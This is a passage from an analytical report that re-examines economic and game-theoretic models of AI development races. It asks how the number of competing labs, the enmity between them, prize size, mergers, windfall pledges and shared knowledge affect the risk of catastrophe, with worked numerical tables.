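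Publishing everyone's capabilities doesn't restore the effect. The leader's safety then depends on its lead. When capabilities are evenly spread, the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as teams are added. But with exponential capabilities, the average lead equals the mean of the distribution however many teams take part. At a mean of 0.5 and enmity 1, the risk is therefore 56.8 percent with either two teams or two hundred.

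So in these two scenarios, the 2013 result depends on a ceiling on capability. A ceiling is plausible if every developer buys the same chips and reads the same papers, but a long tail is plausible if a lead in AI helps a developer build the next system faster, which Choi and colleagues count among the advantages of moving first. None of the race models measures which is closer to the truth.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

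In the 2013 model, each new team receives an independent draw of capability without needing any resources. Real teams need staff and chips, which are scarce. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety.

In the model, when the same industry-wide pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it arrives. Because the total is fixed, an extra firm adds only rivalry. This makes the result a cleaner test of competition than the 2013 one, and a good description of breaking up a company. It fits less well when an entrant brings new money and data centres.

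The model also contains a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below that size, and they keep racing at a negative expected value only when it is above it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result without needing many competitors. Its players suffer the catastrophe whether they win or lose, so the catastrophe cancels out when a player compares moving first with being beaten.

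More resources per firm always speed up the expected arrival of AGI, but they lower the risk at arrival if the industry is below the critical size and raise it if the industry is above. In a market with few firms, extra resources can improve safety because developers can put them into safety as well as new capability, according to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk at arrival in an industry of a few firms and lower it in an industry of many. Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

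The same paper suggests that adding a public AI project that puts safety before speed could improve the race's outcome, partly by encouraging private firms to be more cautious. The 2013 model cannot produce this result because all its teams have the same goals.

### Adding labs with their own computing power

Gan makes the opposite assumption about resources. Each of his labs has its own computing power, and a new lab takes nothing from the others. The labs choose how much of that power goes to capability research, and so how fast they pass through the dangerous stretch of development. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan calls the required amount the hurdle, and in a race between *N* labs it is

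$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows because of the hazard externality, since each lab counts a smaller share of its own danger when there are more labs. The second term grows because each new lab is another rival from which a lab can take some chance of winning the prize. The share π falls as labs join, since each has a business of its own that survives losing the race, but (*N* − 1)π still rises.

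| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power in research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The row for one lab uses Gan's figures for a rule that binds every lab, because a lab without rivals faces the same hurdle, *r*. Adding the first rival causes by far the largest increase. Adding a fifth lab changes nothing, because four labs already put everything into research except the fixed safety share.

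The 75 percent for three labs is an input to Gan's scenario, while the 53 and 81 percent are the results of changing only the number of labs.

Every lab in the table spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, however many rivals it has. Competition raises the danger because labs reach each level of capability earlier, with less accumulated knowledge of how to make it safe. Gan's result therefore supports the claim that more competitors mean more danger, but it can't show that they make a lab spend a smaller share on safety.

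The table also assumes that the industry's total danger at any given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each of *N* labs carries 1/*N* of it. When a fourth lab joins, the work of the other three becomes less dangerous. Gan adopts this rule to isolate the labs' incentives, not to estimate physical risk.

He also tries the alternative, in which each lab brings a fixed hazard of its own, equal to a third of the baseline total. The hurdle becomes

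$$3r+3\kappa\left(1-\frac1N\right)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi+NB},$$

where Π is the prize and *B* is the value of a lab's own business. With his numbers, this gives 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, then, each lab becomes a little more patient as others join. It no longer counts a shrinking fraction of its own danger, and the prize matters less because it has to beat more rivals to get it.

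Total risk still rises in every case Gan computes, from one lab to five, because more labs are doing dangerous work. He describes this as a numerical result, not a theorem. The phrase "more competitors lower safety" could mean that each lab becomes less careful or that the world becomes less safe. In these cases, the world becomes less safe even though each lab becomes more careful.

### Two rivals as the worst number

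A year before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, a single developer is safest, two rivals are the most dangerous, and each additional rival makes the players more careful.

Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. A looser technology is stronger in the competition that follows, but beyond some unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The player with the loosest restrictions therefore sets the risk for all. If no disaster happens, a player with looseness *x* wins with probability

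$$\frac{x^\alpha}{\sum_j x_j^\alpha},$$

where a higher α means that being a little stronger wins more surely. A win is worth π (in this model the value of the prize, not Gan's share), a safe loss 0 and a disaster −1.

When *N* players start from equal positions, slightly loosening its restrictions raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*². This factor falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten, because a small advantage is seldom enough to win against many rivals. The harm the player risks hardly changes with the number of rivals. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", and a player who triggers the disaster suffers it whether or not it was going to win.

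Unlike teams in the 2013 model, Polborn's players therefore cannot discount this harm by their small chance of winning. Which result applies to AI depends on whether a developer can cause the disaster without having won the race.

Polborn illustrates the effect with a prize worth a tenth as much as survival (π = 0.1) and a risk that rises linearly with looseness. For α = 3, his formula gives a 6.7 percent chance of disaster with two players, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten. But the formula only ensures that no player gains from a small change. If five players all choose the looseness it gives, one of them would gain by loosening its restrictions by 35 percent. The table compares the risk from his formula with the lowest risk at which no player gains from a change of any size, calculated for this report.

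| Players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, all changes checked | α = 30, formula | α = 30, all changes checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Two players are still the worst case for safety in this example, but adding more players helps less than the formula suggests, especially when a small advantage almost guarantees a win.

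The result requires that the prize be worth no more than survival. The figures describe the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which every player drops all restrictions. All players also face the same unknown threshold, so a new player who is exactly as careful as the others adds no danger. In Gan's alternative case, by contrast, each lab can fail separately.

The new player must also value winning no more than the player who already values it most. In Polborn's equilibrium all players are equally lax, and of their valuations, only the highest affects how lax they are. One entrant who values winning much more than the others can therefore undo the benefit of several moderate entrants, and a test that only counts competitors would not detect this.

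### Firms that wait for a rival to go first

Competition can also slow firms down. Choi and colleagues compare two rival firms with two that coordinate to maximise their joint profit. Their model has only two firms, so it cannot show the effect of adding a third. Each firm can release its AI now, or test it privately and decide in the next period whether to release it. Releasing a product reveals to the whole market whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after paying for the harm.

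This example applies their payoff formulas to illustrative numbers. The technology is unsafe with probability 0.25, and because both firms build on the same methods, either both products are safe or neither is. A safe product earns a monopolist 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs it 4. When both firms release at once, they split the profit or the liability equally. Payoffs in both periods count equally. Each entry is one firm's expected payoff.

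| What happens in the first period | First mover keeps 90% of the market, tests catch every fault | First mover keeps 55%, tests catch 80% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both wait | 0.375 | 0.195 |
| The firm releases alone | 0.425 | 0.163 |
| The firm waits while its rival releases | 0.075 | 0.338 |

In the middle column, which shows the race to the bottom, releasing is better for a firm whatever its rival does. Both firms release and get 0.25 each, although they would have got 0.375 each if both had waited. In the right-hand column, both firms wait because each would like the other to release first and reveal, at its own expense, whether the technology is safe. They get 0.195 each, less than the 0.25 each would have got from a joint release.

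Choi and colleagues call the second outcome insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profit. They find that when an unsafe product would do great harm to society, the public is best off if neither firm releases early, provided that the second period does not count for too much more than the first. In that case, the firms' reluctance to release early protects the public, and a merger would bring the release forward.

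In their general model, the market is in a race to the bottom when the technology is least likely to be unsafe. As that probability rises, the market first has too little entry, then reaches a point where no firm would release early under any arrangement. The race is more likely when the first-mover advantage is stronger. It is also more likely when the technologies are more similar, because if both products are probably safe, a firm that waits expects to face an established rival later.

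Competitors can learn from a rival's mistake only if they survive it. The argument therefore applies to faulty medical advice or a cyberattack that a company can stop by withdrawing its model, but not to a disaster that destroys every competitor at once, which is the case that the 2013 report and Gan address.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also studies ordinary accidents, using a model of a supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several firms that compete for customers, such as travel agencies that use it to answer questions about bookings. The provider and the firms can all pay for additional safety training. The firm, not the provider, bears the cost of an accident, such as wrong legal advice about a cancellation, and more use leads to more accidents.

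Safety training therefore works like a cheaper production process. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly errors can serve more customers, including some taken from its rivals. With two agencies that offer close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that the rival loses 40 percent of what the safer agency gains. Because an independent agency ignores this loss, which a cartel would count, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Competition among the agencies does not guarantee more safety spending by the provider that builds the model. The provider may still spend too little, because its fees do not capture all the benefit that its safety work creates for the agencies.

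Even here, adding competitors does not necessarily increase safety. If costs, fees and the number of customers stay the same, going from two agencies to five reduces each agency's gain from a safety improvement by about 36 percent, because each sells less. Tsoy compares rivals with a cartel, which does not show that each new firm adds to safety.

The 2013 result reverses in Tsoy's model because whoever causes an accident bears the loss. Competition can reward care when errors drive away a firm's own customers. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and a shared catastrophe would harm careful and careless firms alike, so care would bring no such reward.

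### What this implies for merging teams

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most useful way to change the number of teams. They thought splitting a team could help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also list consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments.

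The 2013 formulas model a merger by removing one team and redrawing the capabilities of the rest. An actual merger combines two particular teams, and its effect on risk depends heavily on which two. Take three teams with public capabilities, enmity 1 and μ = 1, where the risk is 75 percent. Suppose a merged team is as capable as the better of its two parts. If the second and third teams merge, the leader's advantage over its nearest rival does not change, so the risk stays at 75 percent. If the first and second merge, the nearest remaining rival is the former third team, so the lead doubles on average and the risk falls to 50 percent. If two followers instead became stronger by pooling their chips, they could catch up with the leader and make the race more dangerous than before.

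Gan's figures are similarly easy to misread, because they describe a lab that shuts down rather than one that is bought. In his baseline, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, but the third lab's computing power also leaves the race. A buyer would keep the chips and could use them to go faster. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is the better guide to an acquisition because it keeps the industry's total resources the same. In that model, having fewer firms is better.

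How far consolidation goes also matters. If Polborn's assumptions hold, a merger that takes an industry from three developers to two leaves it with the most dangerous number. In Gan's model, each step down improves safety, but going from two labs to one helps more than twice as much as going from three to two (47 percentage points against 22). In both models, most of the danger arrives with the first rival, so the benefit of merging comes mainly from ending the race.

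A sole developer would have no rival to race, but it could still take too little care to avoid harming others. In the one-firm version of the model by Choi and colleagues, the firm releases its product at the best time for society only if its liability equals the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to its own profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm does, the firm would have to pay for half the harm. A firm that pays less than the required amount takes risks that society would refuse. The 2013 model leaves out this problem by assuming that the winner loses everything in a disaster.

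Concentration creates its own dangers after the race ends. Choi and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report (an assessment by a panel that 30 governments nominated), warn that one flaw can disrupt banks, hospitals and security services together when they all depend on a few models. *The Polarity Problem* argues that a world with several power-seeking AGIs tends to be safer than a world with one. That argument is about the number of AGIs that exist, not the number of teams competing to build them, but a merger that leaves one developer makes a world with one AGI more likely. The race models don't account for the harm from that outcome, so they can't show that a monopoly is better overall.

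Teams can get most of the benefit of a merger without merging. In Gan's baseline, three separate labs under a common limit on research have a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 53 percent for two labs that race. Even if the common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance is 47 percent. Such a rule must be enforced because each lab would gain by breaking it, and an agreement among competitors to slow down may raise antitrust problems. Gan notes that under United States guidance, qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting are judged by their actual effects, and he would treat agreements on safety and the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output. By his estimates, a regulator who can enforce even the 12-month rule should prefer it to closing one of the three labs.

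## Testing whether enmity and winner-take-all prizes lower safety

Besides merging teams, Armstrong and colleagues propose making the teams mind less which of them wins. They suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, starting joint projects and agreeing on common aims, in the hope that friendlier teams will build safer AIs.

### What enmity measures

The word suggests hatred, but *e* describes only what a team gets when it loses. In terms of what a team actually values,

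$$e=\frac{\text{value of winning}-\text{value of a rival's safe victory}}{\text{value of winning}-\text{value of a disaster}}.$$

A state that loathes its rival can have the same *e* as a company that is indifferent to its competitor but would go bankrupt if it lost, and the model then predicts the same behaviour for both. Emery-Xu and colleagues also call *e* the opportunity cost of losing the race, and Roussel and colleagues call it the size of the winner's advantage. If the prize is winner-take-all and a team cares only about its own winnings, *e* = 1, because losing leaves the team with nothing, just as a disaster would.

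A prize that goes entirely to the winner produces an *e* of 1 only if the losers have nothing else to lose. For a company that wants only the prize, *e* is 1 whether the prize is a million dollars or a trillion. The size of the prize matters when the company also has something to keep, such as an existing business or the lives of its staff. If the company values that as much as the prize, *e* is 0.5, and if the prize then triples, *e* rises to 0.75. In Polborn's example, where the prize is worth a tenth as much as survival, *e* is only 0.09. A worse disaster also lowers *e*, because it makes the fraction's denominator larger.

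In practical terms, the number *e* is the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to replace a rival's perfectly safe victory with its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Accepting a 10 percent risk on these terms requires only an *e* above 0.1, even though it sounds like extreme hostility. At *e* = 1, an official would accept any risk short of certain disaster.

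### How much safety a friendlier race gains

When five teams know nothing about anyone's capability and μ = 1, their safety level is μ/(*en*), where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 therefore raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the risk of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. With lower enmity, a given cut in safety is just as likely to change which team wins, but the new winner gains less from winning instead of losing.

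*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in earlier contest experiments often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all, which is consistent with these models.

The size of the effect depends on what the teams know. The disaster risks below were calculated for this report from the 2013 rules, for five teams and μ = 1. The last two columns differ because the game with public capabilities has several equilibria when *e* is below 1.

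| Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All public, safest equilibrium | All public, least safe equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 19.9% | 2.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 53.7% | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 90% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

With no information, the danger disappears before enmity reaches zero. Five teams keep full safety whenever *e* is 0.2 or lower.

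When each team knows only its own capability, the risk remains substantial even as enmity shrinks toward zero, approaching 16.7 percent. For example, when enmity is 0.01, a team with a capability of 0.5 keeps a safety level of 0.48. In the races it would win at that level, its best rival has an average capability of 0.4 and a safety level of only 0.38. Extra precautions would therefore often let a less careful team win, so the stronger team cuts safety to prevent that, even though it hardly minds losing in itself. Full safety by every team is also an equilibrium, but only if enmity is exactly zero.

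### Several equilibria when capabilities are public

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. In the 2013 solution, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which is Δ/*e*, and the second team's is 0.2. If the second team instead takes no precautions, the leader loses at any safety level above 0.2, so it chooses exactly 0.2. The second team then cannot win at any safety level, so it has no reason to change either. This is also an equilibrium, and the leader's safety level is half what it is in the 2013 solution.

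More generally, let the second team keep a safety level of *s*₂. The leader's best response is *s*₂ + Δ, the highest level at which it still wins. The second team could overtake it only by going slightly below *s*₂, and this does not pay as long as *s*₂ is at most (1 − *e*)(*s*₂ + Δ). When the lead is smaller than *e*, it follows that

$$0\le s_2\le\frac{(1-e)\Delta}{e},\qquad \Delta\le s_{\text{leader}}\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

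Every pair in this range with $s_{\text{leader}}=s_2+\Delta$ is an equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues report the safest one. In the least safe one, the leader's safety equals its lead, and enmity has no effect on it. With five teams and μ = 1, the average risk in the least safe equilibrium is 83.3 percent at every level of enmity. This derivation and the last column of the table are this report's own calculations.

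There is good reason to expect the safest equilibrium, because the second team in the example never lowers its payoff by raising its safety from 0 to 0.2, and it gains whenever the leader mistakenly keeps too much safety. If the leader keeps a safety level of 0.25, for instance, a second team that takes no precautions wins and is certain to cause a disaster. With a safety level of 0.2, it would have lost to the leader and received 0.125 on average. The limit of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues shows that adding a little luck to the race removes the less safe equilibria for a similar reason.

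But this argument assumes that the leader trusts the second team to reason this way. A leader that suspects the second team of taking no precautions will keep its own safety at 0.2, even if neither team minds losing very much. Better relations between two states might therefore lower *e* without making either more careful, unless each also believes that the other is taking precautions.

### Teams that would prefer a disaster

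Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams with an *e* above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. If a disaster means human extinction, few decision-makers could have that preference. But if it leads only to a ban on the technology, a company about to go bankrupt or a state that fears its rival's dominance could well prefer that no one has AI.

The result of extending the model to such teams depends on what they know (these are again this report's own calculations). If capabilities are public, the second team will give up all precautions to win, so the leader can keep a safety level of only Δ. The second team already takes no precautions at *e* = 1, so greater enmity doesn't lower the leader's safety any further.

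With no information, by contrast, every team still has some safety left to cut, and the formula μ/(*en*) still applies. For five teams and μ = 1, safety falls from 0.2 at *e* = 1 to 0.1 at *e* = 2 and 0.05 at *e* = 4. Once enmity passes 1.2, the five teams are safer with all capabilities public than with none known, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse for enmity up to 1.

### Enmity and the team that is behind

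In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a narrow lead always lowers safety, and the second team never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race in which the state that is behind can win by gambling. In that race, enmity determines whether a narrow lead is dangerous.

Two states gain knowledge of a new military technology over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where *e* is less than 1.

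A simplified version, worked out here, shows how a laggard decides. Suppose that it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses anyway. Waiting gives it −*e*, and deploying gives it −*d* − (1 − *w* − *d*)*e*. Deploying is better if

$$e>\frac{d}{w+d}.$$

With a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, a laggard gambles if its enmity is above 0.25. If poor technology lowers its chance of winning to 5 percent, it gambles only when its enmity is above 0.67. A laggard with no chance of winning never gambles, because its enmity would have to exceed 1.

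This explains why Stafford and his co-authors find that a close race can be safer. A hostile and fairly capable laggard deploys technology that it does not yet understand. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the shared risk falls. A less hostile laggard, or a very weak one, deploys only once it has caught up, so the shared risk rises as the gap closes. They compare the United Kingdom, which would hardly cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, with Russia, which might.

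In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, whatever the gap. Enmity affects only how bad it is to lose, and the wish to avoid losing is the only reason to deploy before the technology is safe. The result needs a qualification similar to the one for the 2013 model, because the race can have several equilibria. The three authors compare the least dangerous equilibrium at each level of enmity, but they do not claim that states will always reach it.

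Lower enmity has one drawback, because fairly friendly states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version if the risk of doing so is above about 20 percent. If research brings that risk below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk is higher than before. States with an enmity of 0.6 deploy it even at higher risks, so the same improvement is more likely to make their race safer. A treaty that reduces hostility is still worthwhile in this model, but it makes small advances in safety research a less reliable way to reduce risk further.

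### How much a larger prize adds

Gan tests the claim about prizes separately, in a model where danger comes from the labs' speed rather than from a safety level they choose directly. He varies the prize while holding fixed how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning it.

The first two columns of the table are this report's own conversions. A winner gets the prize and keeps its business, while a loser keeps only its business, so *e* is the prize divided by the combined value of the prize and the business.

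| Prize, in multiples of one lab's business | Enmity | Computing power in research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.4% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 95% | 81% |

Increasing the prize adds the most danger when the prize is small compared with what the losers keep. A prize worth as much as one lab's business makes the race four times as dangerous as a race with no prize, while raising the prize from three to nine times that amount adds only six percentage points. By then the labs are putting everything except their fixed safety share into research, so they cannot go faster.

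In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe without any prize is still twice the 6 percent that a common limit on research would give. Teams with an enmity of zero keep full safety in the 2013 model with no information, but Gan's labs do not, because each still prefers to arrive sooner and the hazard externality remains.

Gan estimates how much of the danger is due to the prize by removing the contest for the prize and the hazard externality one at a time. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common limit. If he first removes the externality, by making every lab count all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Because each force multiplies the effect of the other, neither 91 nor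 39 percent alone is the prize's true share.

The average of the two orders is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent if Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent. A policy that only shrinks the prize would leave more of the problem in place if the technology is less dangerous than in his baseline.

His test also cannot separate the prize's share from the contest's sensitivity to a head start, because the two affect the speed of the race only through their product. Halving either one gives a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. An observer who sees labs hurrying therefore cannot tell whether the prize is very large, or smaller but almost certain to go to whoever is first.

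### Promising part of the winnings away

If a gap between what the winner and loser get makes a race dangerous, the teams could agree beforehand to narrow it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit to donating a large part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The proposal was intended for other purposes, such as helping people who lose their jobs to automation and limiting inequality. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, added the pledge to the 2013 race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

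Let the winner donate a share τ of the prize. The teams value the donated part less than money of their own, and donation enmity, $e_{wc}$, measures how much less. It runs from 0, if a donation is as good as winning and keeping the money, to 1, if it is as bad as a disaster. A safe victory is now worth 1 − τ$e_{wc}$ to the winner. A loser receives its old payoff from the part the winner keeps and 1 − $e_{wc}$ from the part the winner donates, so the difference between winning and losing shrinks from *e* to *e*(1 − τ). Dividing this difference by the new value of winning gives the effective enmity:

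$$e_{\text{eff}}=\frac{e(1-\tau)}{1-\tau e_{wc}}.$$

The race then proceeds as if enmity had this lower value.

If two firms have public capabilities and an enmity of 1, and one leads by 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.30. If both pledge to donate half of the prize and have a donation enmity of 0.5, effective enmity is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and the leader's safety rises to 0.45. The leader gives away half its winnings but is more likely to have winnings, so its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.34. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.11 because it values the donations too.

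A larger pledge would be even better for both firms. If they promise 82 percent of the prize, the leader keeps full safety and its expected payoff almost doubles, to 0.59. Bova and his co-authors show that, whenever a pledge can help the leader, the leader does best with the smallest pledge that brings full safety.

A leader whose advantage already allows full safety can only lose by pledging. Any other leader can gain by pledging if donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety without a pledge. In the example, the limit is 0.77. If firms decide before they know their capabilities, they have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee full safety. Two firms with μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5 gain by doing so if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. The limit is higher in more dangerous races. For five firms with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives a limit of 0.97, so these firms would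 gain even by pledging the whole prize to a cause they consider only slightly better than a disaster.

The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm can benefit from a safer race while leaving the donating to others. Bova and his co-authors also argue that firms rarely have a reason to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, because withdrawing would bring back the more dangerous race.

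These results assume that teams play the safest equilibrium when capabilities are public. With an effective enmity of two thirds, the leader's safety can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.45. If it stays at 0.30 because the leader expects its follower to take no precautions, the pledge makes no one safer and lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.225.

The model also assumes that capability is fixed, so firms try just as hard to build AI even when they have promised to give away the entire prize. Real companies have to raise money from investors. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to have an incentive to earn more, so they proposed much lower rates. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything higher. In their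 example, a firm that earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion would owe $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profits. A pledge of that size would raise safety in the two-firm race above only from 0.30 to 0.32. Even a firm whose profits equalled all of world output would owe less than half of them. Rates low enough to satisfy shareholders may therefore be too low to make a race much safer.

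Enforcement is the larger problem. The pledge improves safety before the race ends, but the donation is due afterwards, when the winner gains nothing by paying. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting, and concede that a pledge alone probably cannot stop a firm determined to break the law. A firm that has just won the most valuable technology in the world might also have the power to obstruct a court, so the pledge becomes less reliable as the prize grows, even though a larger prize makes it more necessary.

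A pledge raises safety much less if teams doubt that the winner will honour it. If everyone in the example with a pledge of one half believes there is only a 50 percent chance that the winner will pay, the pledge has the same effect as a certain pledge of a quarter. Safety is then 0.35 instead of 0.45, and the pledge gives only a third of the benefit it would have if everyone trusted it. Bova and his co-authors reply that firms with so much to gain have a strong incentive to find a credible form of commitment, but they do not say what would bind the winner. Their model also assumes that the prize can be divided and given away. This is more realistic for market share and profits than for military superiority, so pledges are less useful in a race between states.

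### Whether there is a prize to win

All these calculations assume that finishing first brings a lasting benefit. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny this for the United States and China in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that AI capabilities keep accumulating, with no finish line like the Moon landing, and that a lead does not last because knowledge leaks.

As evidence, Arbel and Tokson note that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also train their models on answers from rivals' models. Anthropic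 reported more than 16 million exchanges in which its models were used this way, made through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson add that customers switch easily between models, so being first does not secure a market.

They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. But those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, and they think both matter less in AI. They argue that a system that improves itself could give its owner a durable lead only if the improvements grow exponentially, and they expect hardware and electricity to set limits first.

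However, the race models require only an advantage for the team that arrives first, not a finish line, and the advantage need not be the whole prize. Roussel and colleagues let the loser of a safe race receive anything from nothing to as much as the winner. In the 2013 model with five teams, no information and μ = 1, an enmity (*e*) of 0.3 lowers safety from 1 to 0.67. Arbel and Tokson call an American lead worth having, so their argument supports an *e* that is low but above zero. Whether it is low enough for full safety depends on μ and the number of teams. In the five-team example, it would have to be 0.2 or less.

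Leaked knowledge can reduce the lead as well as the prize. With public capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so a smaller lead lowers safety and works against the effect of a smaller prize. The results below for the three possibilities were calculated for this report, starting from a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 and using the safest equilibrium.

| What leaks | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
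|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| The finished product, after the race | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Methods, during the race | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The copying of o1 after its release belongs mainly in the second row. Espionage and the hiring of researchers who know a rival's unfinished work belong in the third. Evidence that knowledge spreads quickly is therefore not enough to judge whether the race is safer. We also need to know whether it spreads before or after the winner has secured its advantage.

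Gan describes the extreme case, in which every lab publishes each finding at once. No lab can then get ahead, so they all arrive together and slow down to the pace they would choose under a common limit. If labs delay publication, the publishing lab has a head start for that long, and some of the competition returns. A four-month delay like the one between o1 and DeepSeek's model is much shorter than the decades-long delay for stealth aircraft, but it still gives the publishing lab a head start.

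A team's choice depends on the prize it believes is at stake. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals people intend. An official who thinks so will behave as the models predict for a high *e*, even if the advantage he fears losing would last only four months. Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create one, since each country takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. If they are right that the prize is small, convincing both governments of this would lower *e* even if the two remained as hostile to each other as before.

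## Testing what luck and knowledge of rivals change

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 report support only part of its best-known claim, stated in the abstract, that a race becomes more dangerous the more teams know about one another's capabilities and their own. The formulas support a rise in danger when teams go from knowing nothing to each knowing its own capability, but not a further rise when all capabilities become public.

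Take two teams with enmity 0.5 and a capability range of one unit (μ = 1). With no information, both keep full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team learns only its own capability, the risk is 55.6 percent. If both capabilities then become public, it falls to 41.7 percent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the report that public information can be safer than private when μ and enmity are low, but the abstract and conclusion omit this exception. The online entry *AI race* summarises the finding more accurately, stating that moving from no information to either private or public information raises the risk.

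### Why the order of private and public information changes

These are the risks for two teams with enmity 0.5.

| μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |

When μ is no larger than *e*, public information is safer than private for any number of teams and any enmity below 1, because a fall in enmity raises safety more when capabilities are public. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader whose lead is public doubles its safety, from Δ to 2Δ. A team that knows only its own capability *x* raises its safety by only a third, from *x*/2 to *x*/1.5, because it still worries about losing to a less careful rival.

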